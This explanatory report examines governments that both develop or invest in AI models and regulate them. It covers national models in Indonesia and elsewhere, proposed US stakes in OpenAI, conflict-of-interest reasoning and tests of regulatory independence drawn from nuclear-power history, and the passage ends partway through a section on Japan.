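# Governments as Both Developers and Regulators of Frontier AI Models

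## How governments came to build and regulate AI models at once

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, not from rules that programmers write by hand. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trains on text and produces text. Private companies built the first widely used large language models, and most governments first approached them as regulators. Since about 2023, many governments have also paid for such models, bought shares in the companies that make them, or trained them in state laboratories. A government that does any of these things while also regulating or evaluating AI models has a dual role.

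A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026, most frontier models come from private American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A national model is a large AI model that a state builds, owns, funds or sponsors as its own. Most are well below the frontier. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is a fair example. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists its first versions at 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against about 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has never published one, but the gap is so wide that an error in the estimate would matter little. National models have grown since then, as have other models. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI had a 70-billion-parameter version by mid-2025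 that runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, while many large models need sixteen or more, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia's GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*.

Most national models are less capable than frontier models, which limits the harm they can do today. A small chatbot can mislead a patient or leak personal data, but it is far less likely than a frontier model to help somebody attack a power grid. Part of the concern is therefore about later national models. Some governments are trying hard to catch up, and if they succeed, the ministries and funds that run these programs now would probably still be in charge.

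### Why states want models of their own

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act and extended it to cover the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Other governments started building models. In 2023, Taiwan began a US$7.4 million project to adapt the American company Meta's Llama models to Taiwanese material, and Singapore put about US$52 million into SEA-LION. In late 2024, Chavez listed seven governments that were directly promoting their own models.

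By 2023, some European governments were already supporting AI developers while negotiating how to regulate them. Late that year, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that regulation on its own could hold back a country's AI industry. Chavez notes that the French and German governments also supported the financing rounds of two domestic developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that year. The timing is equally consistent with a sincere view about industrial policy and a wish to protect favored companies.

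Governments give several reasons for wanting a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) lists national security and economic competitiveness among the most prominent, along with oversight of AI systems and a wish for AI that fits local languages and values. An error in Taiwan illustrates the last reason. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. It gave the date of National Day as October 1, which is China's, instead of October 10, which is Taiwan's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse.

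The other recurring worry is dependence on foreign suppliers. Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might become too expensive, become unavailable or change suddenly. In July 2026, Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, said control of AI would become "a choke point for major countries to maintain their dominance", as quoted in Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026).

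A national model rarely removes that dependence. Taiwan's project and the first Sahabat-AI both started from Llama. According to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, companies in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has about 90% of the market for the machines that print them. Stanford HAI's researchers consider a fully domestic supply chain too costly for most countries, and unnecessary. Many national models are therefore foreign models with added local training, and a state that sponsors one inherits whatever flaws and safeguards the foreign developer left in the base model.

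Some governments pursue "AI sovereignty" mainly through regulation. Stanford HAI cites France and Brazil as examples of states that build up their capacity for oversight under that name. A government that does not want to leave AI to foreign companies has reason to write rules and to build a model, and it often does both.

### The roles a state can hold

Seven roles cover most of what states now do.

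- A funder pays for development, or supplies computing power or staff, without taking a share in the result. India's IndiaAI Mission, a program of about US$1.14 billion, supports private developers such as Sarvam AI, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) describe in *Sovereign AI*.
- A shareholder owns part of a company that develops models. In May 2026 Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, Danantara, held less than 1% of GoTo, one of the two companies behind Sahabat-AI, according to Shofa (2026), in *Danantara buys less than 1% stake in GoTo*.
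- An owner controls the developer outright. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN, a company that runs data centers and trains Arabic language models.
- A builder trains the model in its own institutions. Thailand's National Science and Technology Development Agency released a Thai model, Pathumma, in early 2025.
- A customer uses the model in public services. The Indonesian government is working with the company Hippocratic AI on a system, based on Sahabat-AI, that could help women over 50 book mammograms, according to NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals*.
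- An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds. The US Commerce Department has a center for this, CAISSI, which went by the name CAISI until 2026.
- A regulator makes binding rules or enforces them. The European Commission's AI Office does this for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

The first four roles range from giving a grant to having full control. A government that gives a grant does not profit if the developer's value rises, although the minister who announced it still has a reputation at stake. A government that holds shares gains or loses with the company. One that owns the company can also appoint the board, and HUMAIN's chairman is the Saudi crown prince. Many arrangements fall in between. The Canadian government led a financing round for the developer Cohere in 2024, and Britain has set up a £500 million Sovereign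 AI Unit.

States also move along this range. Singh and Sengupta, writing in November 2025, placed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at the state-led end and the United States close to the market-led end. That description of the United States soon became dated. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that his administration was considering whether the government should own part of OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a bill under which the government would take a 50% share of the leading AI companies, along with votes and seats on their boards. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?*, an opinion essay by the security specialist Raditio Ghifiardi, recounts both episodes and critics' fear that a government will regulate a company too leniently if it owns shares in it.

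### What safety regulation consists of

An evaluator's finding binds nobody until an official with legal powers acts on it. If an evaluator discovers that a new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, it can tell the developer, tell the rest of the government, or publish the finding. A regulator, which may be the same office, can order the developer to fix the model or keep it off the market, and can fine the developer if it refuses.

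Safety regulation of a model usually relies on four tools. Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards, ideally before release. Documentation is a written record of how the developer trained the model and of its known limits. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. The fourth tool is the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Without it, a regulator can do little about a developer that reports a danger and carries on.

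The EU's AI Act has all four. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, though the rules are lighter for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

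That threshold leaves out many national models. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest of the first SEA-LION models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 980 billion tokens, which implies about 4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/240 of the EU's threshold. A European national model of that size would normally avoid the heavier duties because it is small, regardless of who owned it.

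### Eight jurisdictions compared

The state's role varies widely by country. In the United States, the Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific discovery. In July 2026, Trump committed US$5 billion to expanding it (Simamora, 2026, *Trump Kucurkan Rp81 Triliun untuk Perluas Program AI Nasional*). South Korea promised computing power and staff to five groups of companies and researchers to develop a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. The Emirati state trains models in a public research institute and invests through MGX, a US$100 billion vehicle anchored by the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42.

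| Jurisdiction | Model or program | The state's stake | Body that makes or enforces AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission | Funds and builds, through the Department of Energy | No single AI regulator; CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, evaluates models |
| European Union | OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models; public supercomputers and planned "gigafactories" | Grants and shared funding of computing centers | European Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other AI |
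| South Korea | Korean foundation model project, at first with five consortia | Computing power and staff | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, including Sarvam AI's models | Grants and subsidized computing | Ministry of Electronics and IT |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN's Arabic models | Ownership through the Public Investment Fund | Saudi Data and AI Authority |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models; MGX | Builds through a state research institute; invests through MGX | Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, in Abu Dhabi, shapes policy |
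| China | Models from state-owned companies, such as China Telecom's TeleChat | Majority ownership of the developer | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies |
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | About 9.6% of Indosat and, in May 2026, under 1% of GoTo | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs drafts the rules |

State ownership does not reliably show how closely the developer and the regulator are connected. According to an essay in Modern Diplomacy, India takes no equity, and the ministry sets policy independently of any state-owned operator. However, the same ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission.

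### Indonesia: Danantara and Sahabat-AI

Indonesia took on most of these roles before it had an AI law. Sahabat-AI began in November 2024 as a joint project of Indosat, a telecoms operator, and GoTo, a ride-hailing and e-commerce group. Indosat's engineers further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on Indonesian text, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the software. The larger 2025 version also works in regional languages such as Javanese and Balinese. Indosat described it to Fortune (2025) as "a national asset".

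Indosat, the company that leads Indonesia's national model, is under foreign control. The Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo holds 65.6% of it and an Indonesian state asset-management company holds 9.63%, according to Simply Wall St's *PT Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison Tbk*. Danantara's purchase of GoTo shares had little to do with AI. The government's stated aim was to cut the commission on ride-hailing fares from 20% to 8%.

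Danantara's possible future role matters more than its current one. The fund is taking over Indonesia's dozens of state-owned enterprises, and Fortune (2025) reported critics' concerns about its governance. In August 2025, a government strategy paper proposed that Danantara also manage most of a sovereign AI fund, which would start between 2027 and 2029. The paper gave no size for the AI fund, according to The Jakarta Post (2025), which put Danantara's assets at over US$900 billion. A year later, Antara News' *Danantara to drive AI adoption across state-owned enterprises* (2026) reported that Danantara planned to prioritize AI adoption across state enterprises in the third year of its five-year program.

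Danantara does not write the AI rules, and a separate agency, BP BUMN, regulates state enterprises, so Modern Diplomacy's essay overstates Danantara's role in AI when it calls the fund "owner and referee under one roof". But ownership and regulation are not fully separate. In January 2026 BP BUMN took over more than 516 million shares in the state telecoms company Telkom, about 0.5% of the company, from Danantara's asset-management arm, according to VOI's *516.02 Million Telkom Shares Transferred from Danantara m to BP BUMN* (2026).

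The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs has the clearer dual role. In February 2026 it and Indosat launched Sahabat-AI as a phone app, and the minister, Meutya Hafid, encouraged "all layers of society" to use it, according to *Komdigi and Indosat introduce 'Sahabat-AI' to strengthen Indonesia's digital sovereignty* (Carmona, 2026). By late June the ministry had sent the State Secretariat drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one setting out a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. The headline of Juwita's (2026) report on the drafts, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, points to lobbying by American companies, which can put pressure on the government even where the state holds no shares.

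In September the government was still preparing the ethics rules, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). Two months later a parliamentary commission asked for an AI bill on the 2027 legislative program, and its deputy chairman, Dave Laksono, complained that Malaysia and Singapore were ahead. According to Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026), the head of parliament's legislation body replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if the required academic study was already written, and would otherwise have to wait for the medium term.

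## When the owner is also the referee: the conflict of interest

Indonesia's communications ministry promotes Sahabat-AI while it drafts the country's AI rules, and many people would call that a conflict of interest. The phrase has a fairly exact meaning in professional ethics, which determines how much a critic of such a government has to prove.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave an influential definition of conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article about doctors and medical researchers. A professional's primary interest is the duty the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health. A secondary interest is anything else that might sway the professional, such as money or a friend's career. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have too much influence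 on judgments about the primary one. Secondary interests are usually legitimate. It is fine for a surgeon to earn a living, for example, but the fee should not affect the decision to operate.

According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgment and they have an interest that makes it less reliable than it would normally be. A conflict therefore requires discretion, so a clerk who must stamp every complete form can't have one. An official who decides whether a model is safe enough to release has a great deal of discretion. A conflict also exists before anybody does anything wrong. An inspector who owns shares in a factory has one even if the inspection is honest and flawless.

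A state with a dual role has a primary duty to protect public safety. Its secondary interest may be the value of a shareholding, a minister's reputation or a military advantage. Thompson judged the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision, and by how much harm would follow if it did. A larger stake and wider discretion make influence more likely. By that measure, a one-off grant for a small language model creates a mild conflict, while a government that owns half of a frontier developer and also decides when that developer may release its models has a severe one.

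Weak regulation can have other causes, which need different remedies. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the economist George Stigler's classic account from 1971, an industry has more to gain from favorable rules than each citizen has to lose, so it lobbies harder. This can happen to a ministry that owns no shares. Ordinary bias is a mistaken leaning without a stake in the outcome, as when an official believes that people exaggerate the dangers of AI. Selling the government's shares would not correct that bias, though evidence might. Under industry self-regulation, a developer judges its own product and no outside body checks the result. A government that regulates a developer it owns outright comes close to this, except that it can also write its own exemptions into law.

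### The proposals for US government stakes

The United States is the hard case, because its AI companies are at the frontier and its government already influences when they release models. In June 2026, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* made public talks about the government taking shares in AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to the report. Companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and households might receive the returns as a dividend. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

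Trump confirmed the talks on June 5. He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He also said that if Americans benefited from the success of AI, they were "going to like it better" (Fortune, 2026).

In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part. The free-market R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* described the administration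 as "moving to take" the stake. That seems too strong, since Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the conversations were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, goes much further. It would collect the government's 50% through a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Any new AI company that reached the bill's threshold would also owe the tax, Newsday (2026) reported. Altman and Sanders met to discuss the plan, and accounts of the meeting differ slightly. People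 with knowledge of the conversation said Altman accepted the principle but not the 50%, according to Euronews (2026). Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman "was not enthusiastic".

The administration has made similar deals outside AI. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting federal grants into shares. The stake cost US$8.9 billion and is passive, with no seat on the board, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). By June 2026 the shares had risen about fourfold, and the White House was calling the deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". That return makes the OpenAI idea look financially attractive. But Intel does not need federal safety approval to launch a processor, so its case is little help in judging how ownership affects a safety regulator.

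As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have received any OpenAI shares. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the company's valuation at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The delay leaves more time to negotiate a public stake before ordinary investors can buy shares.

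### The argument, premise by premise

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, made the main criticism to NOTUS. The government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", and might hold back on safety rules to protect its investment. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The state gains when its model, or the company that makes it, succeeds.
2. Strict safety regulation can reduce that gain.
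3. The officials who regulate feel the gain themselves, or answer to people who do.
4. So regulation will tend to be too weak, meaning weaker than the same officials would choose if the state had no stake.

**The state gains.** A state that owns shares in a company gains when the company does well. Even a 5% shareholding could corrupt regulators in a way that the US government's 21% tax on corporate profits does not, because nobody follows the tax receipts from a single company, while a listed company's share price changes all day and a named official can boast about it. Where a state has only given grants, as India has, the gain is mostly prestige, which is harder to measure and to sell off.

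**Strict regulation can reduce the value of the government's stake.** Suppose the government holds 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. A regulator finds a dangerous flaw in a new model and orders OpenAI to hold it back, which lowers the company's value by 10%. The government's stake would lose $4.26 billion in value. A 50% stake would lose ten times as much.

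| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Loss if the company's value falls 10% | $4.26 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Value at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| Loss if the company's value falls 10% | $6.25 billion | $62.5 billion |

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $4.26 billion is roughly five hours of spending, and a treasury could absorb that. The Sanders fund would have far more at stake because it would hold half of every large AI company. His office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes a 5% annual dividend, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. If a safety rule cut the whole sector's value by 10%, each person's payment would drop by about $100. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value.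 That is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people would still notice the smaller payments.

The sum leaves out the reason for the order. Let H be the harm the order can be expected to prevent (its probability times its cost) and C the order's full cost to society, including investors' losses and the delay to customers. A public-minded regulator issues the order when H is greater than C. Public ownership changes neither H nor C; it only moves part of C from private investors to the state. A regulator who also worries about the public portfolio counts that part twice and acts only when H is greater than C + L, where L is the loss on the state's holding. In the example, L is $4.26 billion for the small stake and $42.6 billion for the large one. The conflict of interest is this higher threshold, which blocks orders whose benefits exceed their costs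 by less than L.

The 10% is also an assumption, and it may be high for a short delay. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, yet its November valuation was 47% above the March figure. Valuations can also move by about 10% for reasons unrelated to safety. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cut its own target from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, about 11%, because investors were less interested than it had hoped. A disaster would hurt the shareholders too, so an owner has a selfish reason to want a reasonably safe product. The owner's interests differ from the public's mainly over harms that the company would not have to pay for.

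**Officials who oversee AI companies benefit when the government's shares rise, or report to people who do.** Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reportedly warned Altman in June not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. He had also been discussing who should hold the government's AI shares. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children. The government's center for testing AI models is in Lutnick's department. A scientist there who checks whether a model helps with bioweapons gets nothing from a higher share price, but the scientist's superiors might get political credit for it, as the White House has tried to do with Intel.

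Bessent's version would weaken this premise more than Lutnick's, because if families owned the shares directly, no official would have a portfolio to report on. The details were still open in June. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that it was unclear even whether the proceeds would go to the Treasury, where Congress would decide how to spend them, or to a separate fund.

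**So regulation will tend to be too weak.** The events of June and July do not settle whether this is true. The government delayed GPT-5.6 only six days before the 5% figure became public, so talk of a stake had not made it lenient, but it did not own anything yet. The companies may also have been offering shares because the government was being strict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Axios thought Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum on AI standards might let the government invest "without having as heavy a hand in regulation". If the companies are offering shares in return for lighter regulation, regulation would weaken before the government received its first dividend.

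The nearest American precedent may be a deal over computer chips. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. The government restricts those sales for security reasons, but it now loses revenue whenever it refuses a license. Outsiders can't tell from the deal whether the money has changed any decision. Stronger evidence comes from older industries, in comparisons of how agencies enforce the same rules against public and private operators.

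The argument that ownership tends to make regulators lenient is fairly convincing when the government has a large stake and the officials who manage it also control model releases. It is weaker for a passive 5% stake. The government's wish to stay ahead of China is probably a stronger reason for leniency than a stake worth a few billion dollars on paper, and that wish does not depend on owning shares.

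### Objections to the argument

Defenders of public ownership can reply that a state exists to serve the public, not to make a profit, so its financial gain is not a private temptation. They have a point, since a perfectly public-minded government would use the H and C test and ignore L. But governments act through people, and those who run an investment fund usually have a duty to earn a return. In that case it may be more accurate to say that two public duties conflict, but the safety judgment still becomes less reliable, which is what matters on Davis's definition.

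Sanders argues, more boldly, that ownership is itself a safety measure. His commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, so Americans could "say no to some of their harmful projects", as he told NPR. Half of a company's votes would give the commission a great deal of control, and an inside owner might learn of a danger long before a regulator does. A passive 5% stake brings almost no control and no such early warning, but it still creates a conflict of interest.

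A government can also control AI companies without owning them. For most of June 2026, the first US export controls applied to an AI model forced Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, although the government owned no Anthropic shares. Ownership might still be useful where no law applies, for instance to stop a risky training run. But it could also lead to a bailout. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government that owned half of the companies would have every incentive to make sure they never fail. NOTUS raised the same possibility about the voluntary scheme. A regulator's strongest threat is to shut a product down, and that threat is weaker if the government cannot let the company collapse.

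On the figures above, a private company that polices itself has a worse conflict of interest than a state that does the same. Its shareholders would bear the full $85.2 billion loss from a safety order, while most of the harm from a dangerous model might fall on other people, whom a state at least has to care about. OpenAI and Anthropic began with public-spirited missions, but market incentives turned each into a corporation that guards "future investor value rather than the public interest", according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

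This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it compares public ownership with the wrong alternative, because the United States could instead regulate private developers from outside. A 5% public stake would leave the other 95% in private hands, with the same incentives as before, and would give the outside regulator a financial interest too. The argument is stronger for full nationalization, which could remove the profit motive but would also leave the regulator with no separate owner to fine.

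Finally, voters can punish a government whose model does harm, and they may well want to, since 55% of Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac polling cited by NOTUS. But elections work best on failures that people can see and trace to a decision. A regulator that skips a test usually faces no consequences, because most untested models cause no disaster, and when one does, the officials responsible may have left office. A dividend would also change what voters want. Under the Sanders plan, strict rules would reduce payments by about $100 a year for the same people who might suffer from weak ones. Trump evidently expected payments to make people like AI more, and he may be right.

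### Too harsh on everyone else

A government that owns part of an AI company can apply the same rules too leniently to that company and too strictly to its competitors. If the government held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, a long safety review of an Anthropic model would tend to raise the value of those shares.

There is no evidence that this happened in June, when both companies faced restrictions and the government owned neither. But if the export controls on Anthropic had come a year after a government investment in OpenAI, Anthropic would have had grounds for suspicion even if the security reasons were sound, and outsiders could not easily have checked those reasons. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Foreign regulators might discount American safety test results for the same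 reason, and so miss useful warnings.

Altman's plan to include every leading developer would remove most of the government's reason to favor one over another. At July's prices, 5% of Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion, slightly more than 5% of OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the government would still have a reason to go easy on the group and be hard on outsiders, such as start-ups or the makers of free, downloadable models. It was unclear whether the White House would seek shares in newer labs such as Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. The Sanders bill handles this better, because its tax would reach newcomers once they grew large enough. But its commission would vote half the shares of companies that are supposed to compete with each other.

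Governments have faced this problem before in telecoms and electricity, where a ministry often owned the main operator and also licensed its rivals. The standard advice is in the *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, first published in 2005 and last revised in 2024. The guidelines recommend clearly separating the state's role as owner from its other roles that affect the market, especially regulation. They are not binding, and their main concern is fair competition, with safety a side benefit. They also address companies that a state controls, so a passive 5% stake in OpenAI would probably fall outside them.

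Formally separating ownership from testing may achieve little. Washington could put its shares in a new fund, leave the testing to the Commerce Department's center and forbid the two staffs to talk to each other, but the president would still appoint the people in charge of both.

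## What makes a regulator independent of the state's own developer

When a regulator and a developer answer to the same president, whether the regulator can be independent depends on what independence consists of. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly in telecoms, energy and finance, where governments opened state monopolies to competition and set up agencies to regulate the new markets.

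### Independence in law and in practice

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability, in law and in practice, to decide against the interests of the state's own developers. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) distinguish formal independence, which the statute grants, from de facto independence, which is how freely the agency acts from day to day. An agency needs de facto independence from both politicians and the companies it regulates. When those companies are private, more of one can mean less of the other, because an agency that no minister controls may come to favor the industry. When the state owns the developer, the minister and the regulated company share an interest, and the agency has no one to support it against them.

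Gilardi's index of formal independence scores an agency's statute on about twenty items. They cover the head and the board (length of term, grounds for dismissal, whether they may hold other public posts), the agency's obligations to government and parliament, its finances and staffing, and its powers. Each item gets a score from 0 to 1. For example, a ban on reappointing the head scores 1, a single reappointment 0.5 and unlimited reappointment 0. An early version averaged the items within five groups and then averaged the groups. One group had only one item, whether the agency shared its powers with another body, so that item made up a fifth of the total, six times as much as any item about the head.

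Gilardi (2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 European countries and found that economic regulators were more independent than those for food, medicines and the environment. A likely reason is that governments give up control where they need to reassure investors. AI safety looks more like food, medicines and environmental regulation than economic regulation.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used data on 175 agencies worldwide to check whether the items used to measure formal independence all measure the same thing. Their model estimates each agency's underlying independence from its answers, allowing for random error, how easy each item is, and how strongly it reflects independence. They found that it made no difference to formal independence whether the government or the parliament appointed the agency's head, or whether the agency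 was the only regulator in its field. How many powers an agency has is a separate matter from whether it can use them without a minister's orders.

A statute that makes a regulator formally independent gives only limited assurance that it will be independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators in which the link between the two was weak and not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) covered 87 agencies and measured actual independence by how often agency heads left, and how often they did so within six months of a change of government. It found that formal independence helped modestly, and that a comparable improvement in the country's general respect for law helped about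 twice as much. Turnover is a crude measure, though, since a head who always obeys the minister may also stay for years.

A more basic problem with using this research here is that Hanretty and Koop define regulation as rules for the private sector and leave out public ownership. The nearest evidence on state-owned companies is Edwards and Waverman's *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), which examines the fees that new phone companies in the EU paid the established operator to connect calls. Public ownership of the operator was associated with higher fees, which suggests that governments were protecting their investment, but the effect was smaller where the regulator had more legal independence. These findings concern fees and may not apply to safety decisions.

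### Five tests

The research and the history of safety agencies suggest five questions to ask about any state with a dual role.

1. Who appoints the head, and who can remove the head? Removal matters more. A long fixed term and narrow grounds for dismissal let a regulator deliver bad news and keep the job, whoever made the appointment.
2. Who sets the budget? Budget rules carried little weight in Hanretty and Koop's model, with a β of about 0.15 against 1.16 for a fixed term. But β measures how well an item fits with the rest of the statute. It does not measure how much damage a hostile paymaster can do.
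3. Do the regulator and the developer share a superior? The closest item in the index is whether the head may hold another public post, and it had the highest β of all, 1.52.
4. Can the regulator bind state bodies? Strictly, this is about power and not independence. But a regulator with no authority over a ministry's model cannot decide against that ministry, however free it is otherwise.
5. Can it publish without permission? For an evaluator with no legal powers, publishing may be the only way to have any effect.

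### The Atomic Energy Commission

For twenty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes these jobs as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". According to a longer history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

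The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held no shares in the power companies. It gave them free research and waived fuel charges for seven years, but the companies paid for their own plants. Its leaders feared losing what Commissioner Thomas Murray called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and Democrats in Congress complained that it was moving too slowly. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would end the technology before it could develop. National rivalry was therefore enough to create a strong secondary interest without any financial stake.

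In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. Their rules allowed this because a builder needed to give only "reasonable assurance" of safety at that stage and could settle open questions before the plant started up. That made sense for an immature technology, but it meant the AEC would face its hardest safety decisions after the company had paid to build the plant.

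The permit caused a fight with Congress, which in 1957 required the advisory committee to make its reports on license applications public. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, with no known injuries.

On paper, the AEC did well on the first test because the president could remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the same five commissioners were both promoters and regulators, so this protected them equally in both roles.

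By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had poor credibility on safety. It held hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident, and some of its own scientists testified that they had doubts. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) acknowledged growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the AEC's regulation and promotion of nuclear power, but listed separating the two as an "additional purpose" of the bill. The first purpose was to bring energy research into one agency so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy, perhaps by 1984. President Nixon had asked Congress to hurry because of the energy crisis, and safety reform passed partly because it came with a plan for faster development.

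President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new research administration took over development. In 1977, that administration became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), which now runs the Genesis Mission. The NRC could license private plants and a few of the government's own energy facilities, but it had no authority over most government reactors or any weapons work, so it only partly passed the fourth test.

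### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan promoted and regulated nuclear power through the same ministry until 2012. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and officials moved between promotional and regulatory work during their careers. In July 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it four years earlier to arrange for supporters to speak at a public meeting about one of its plants.

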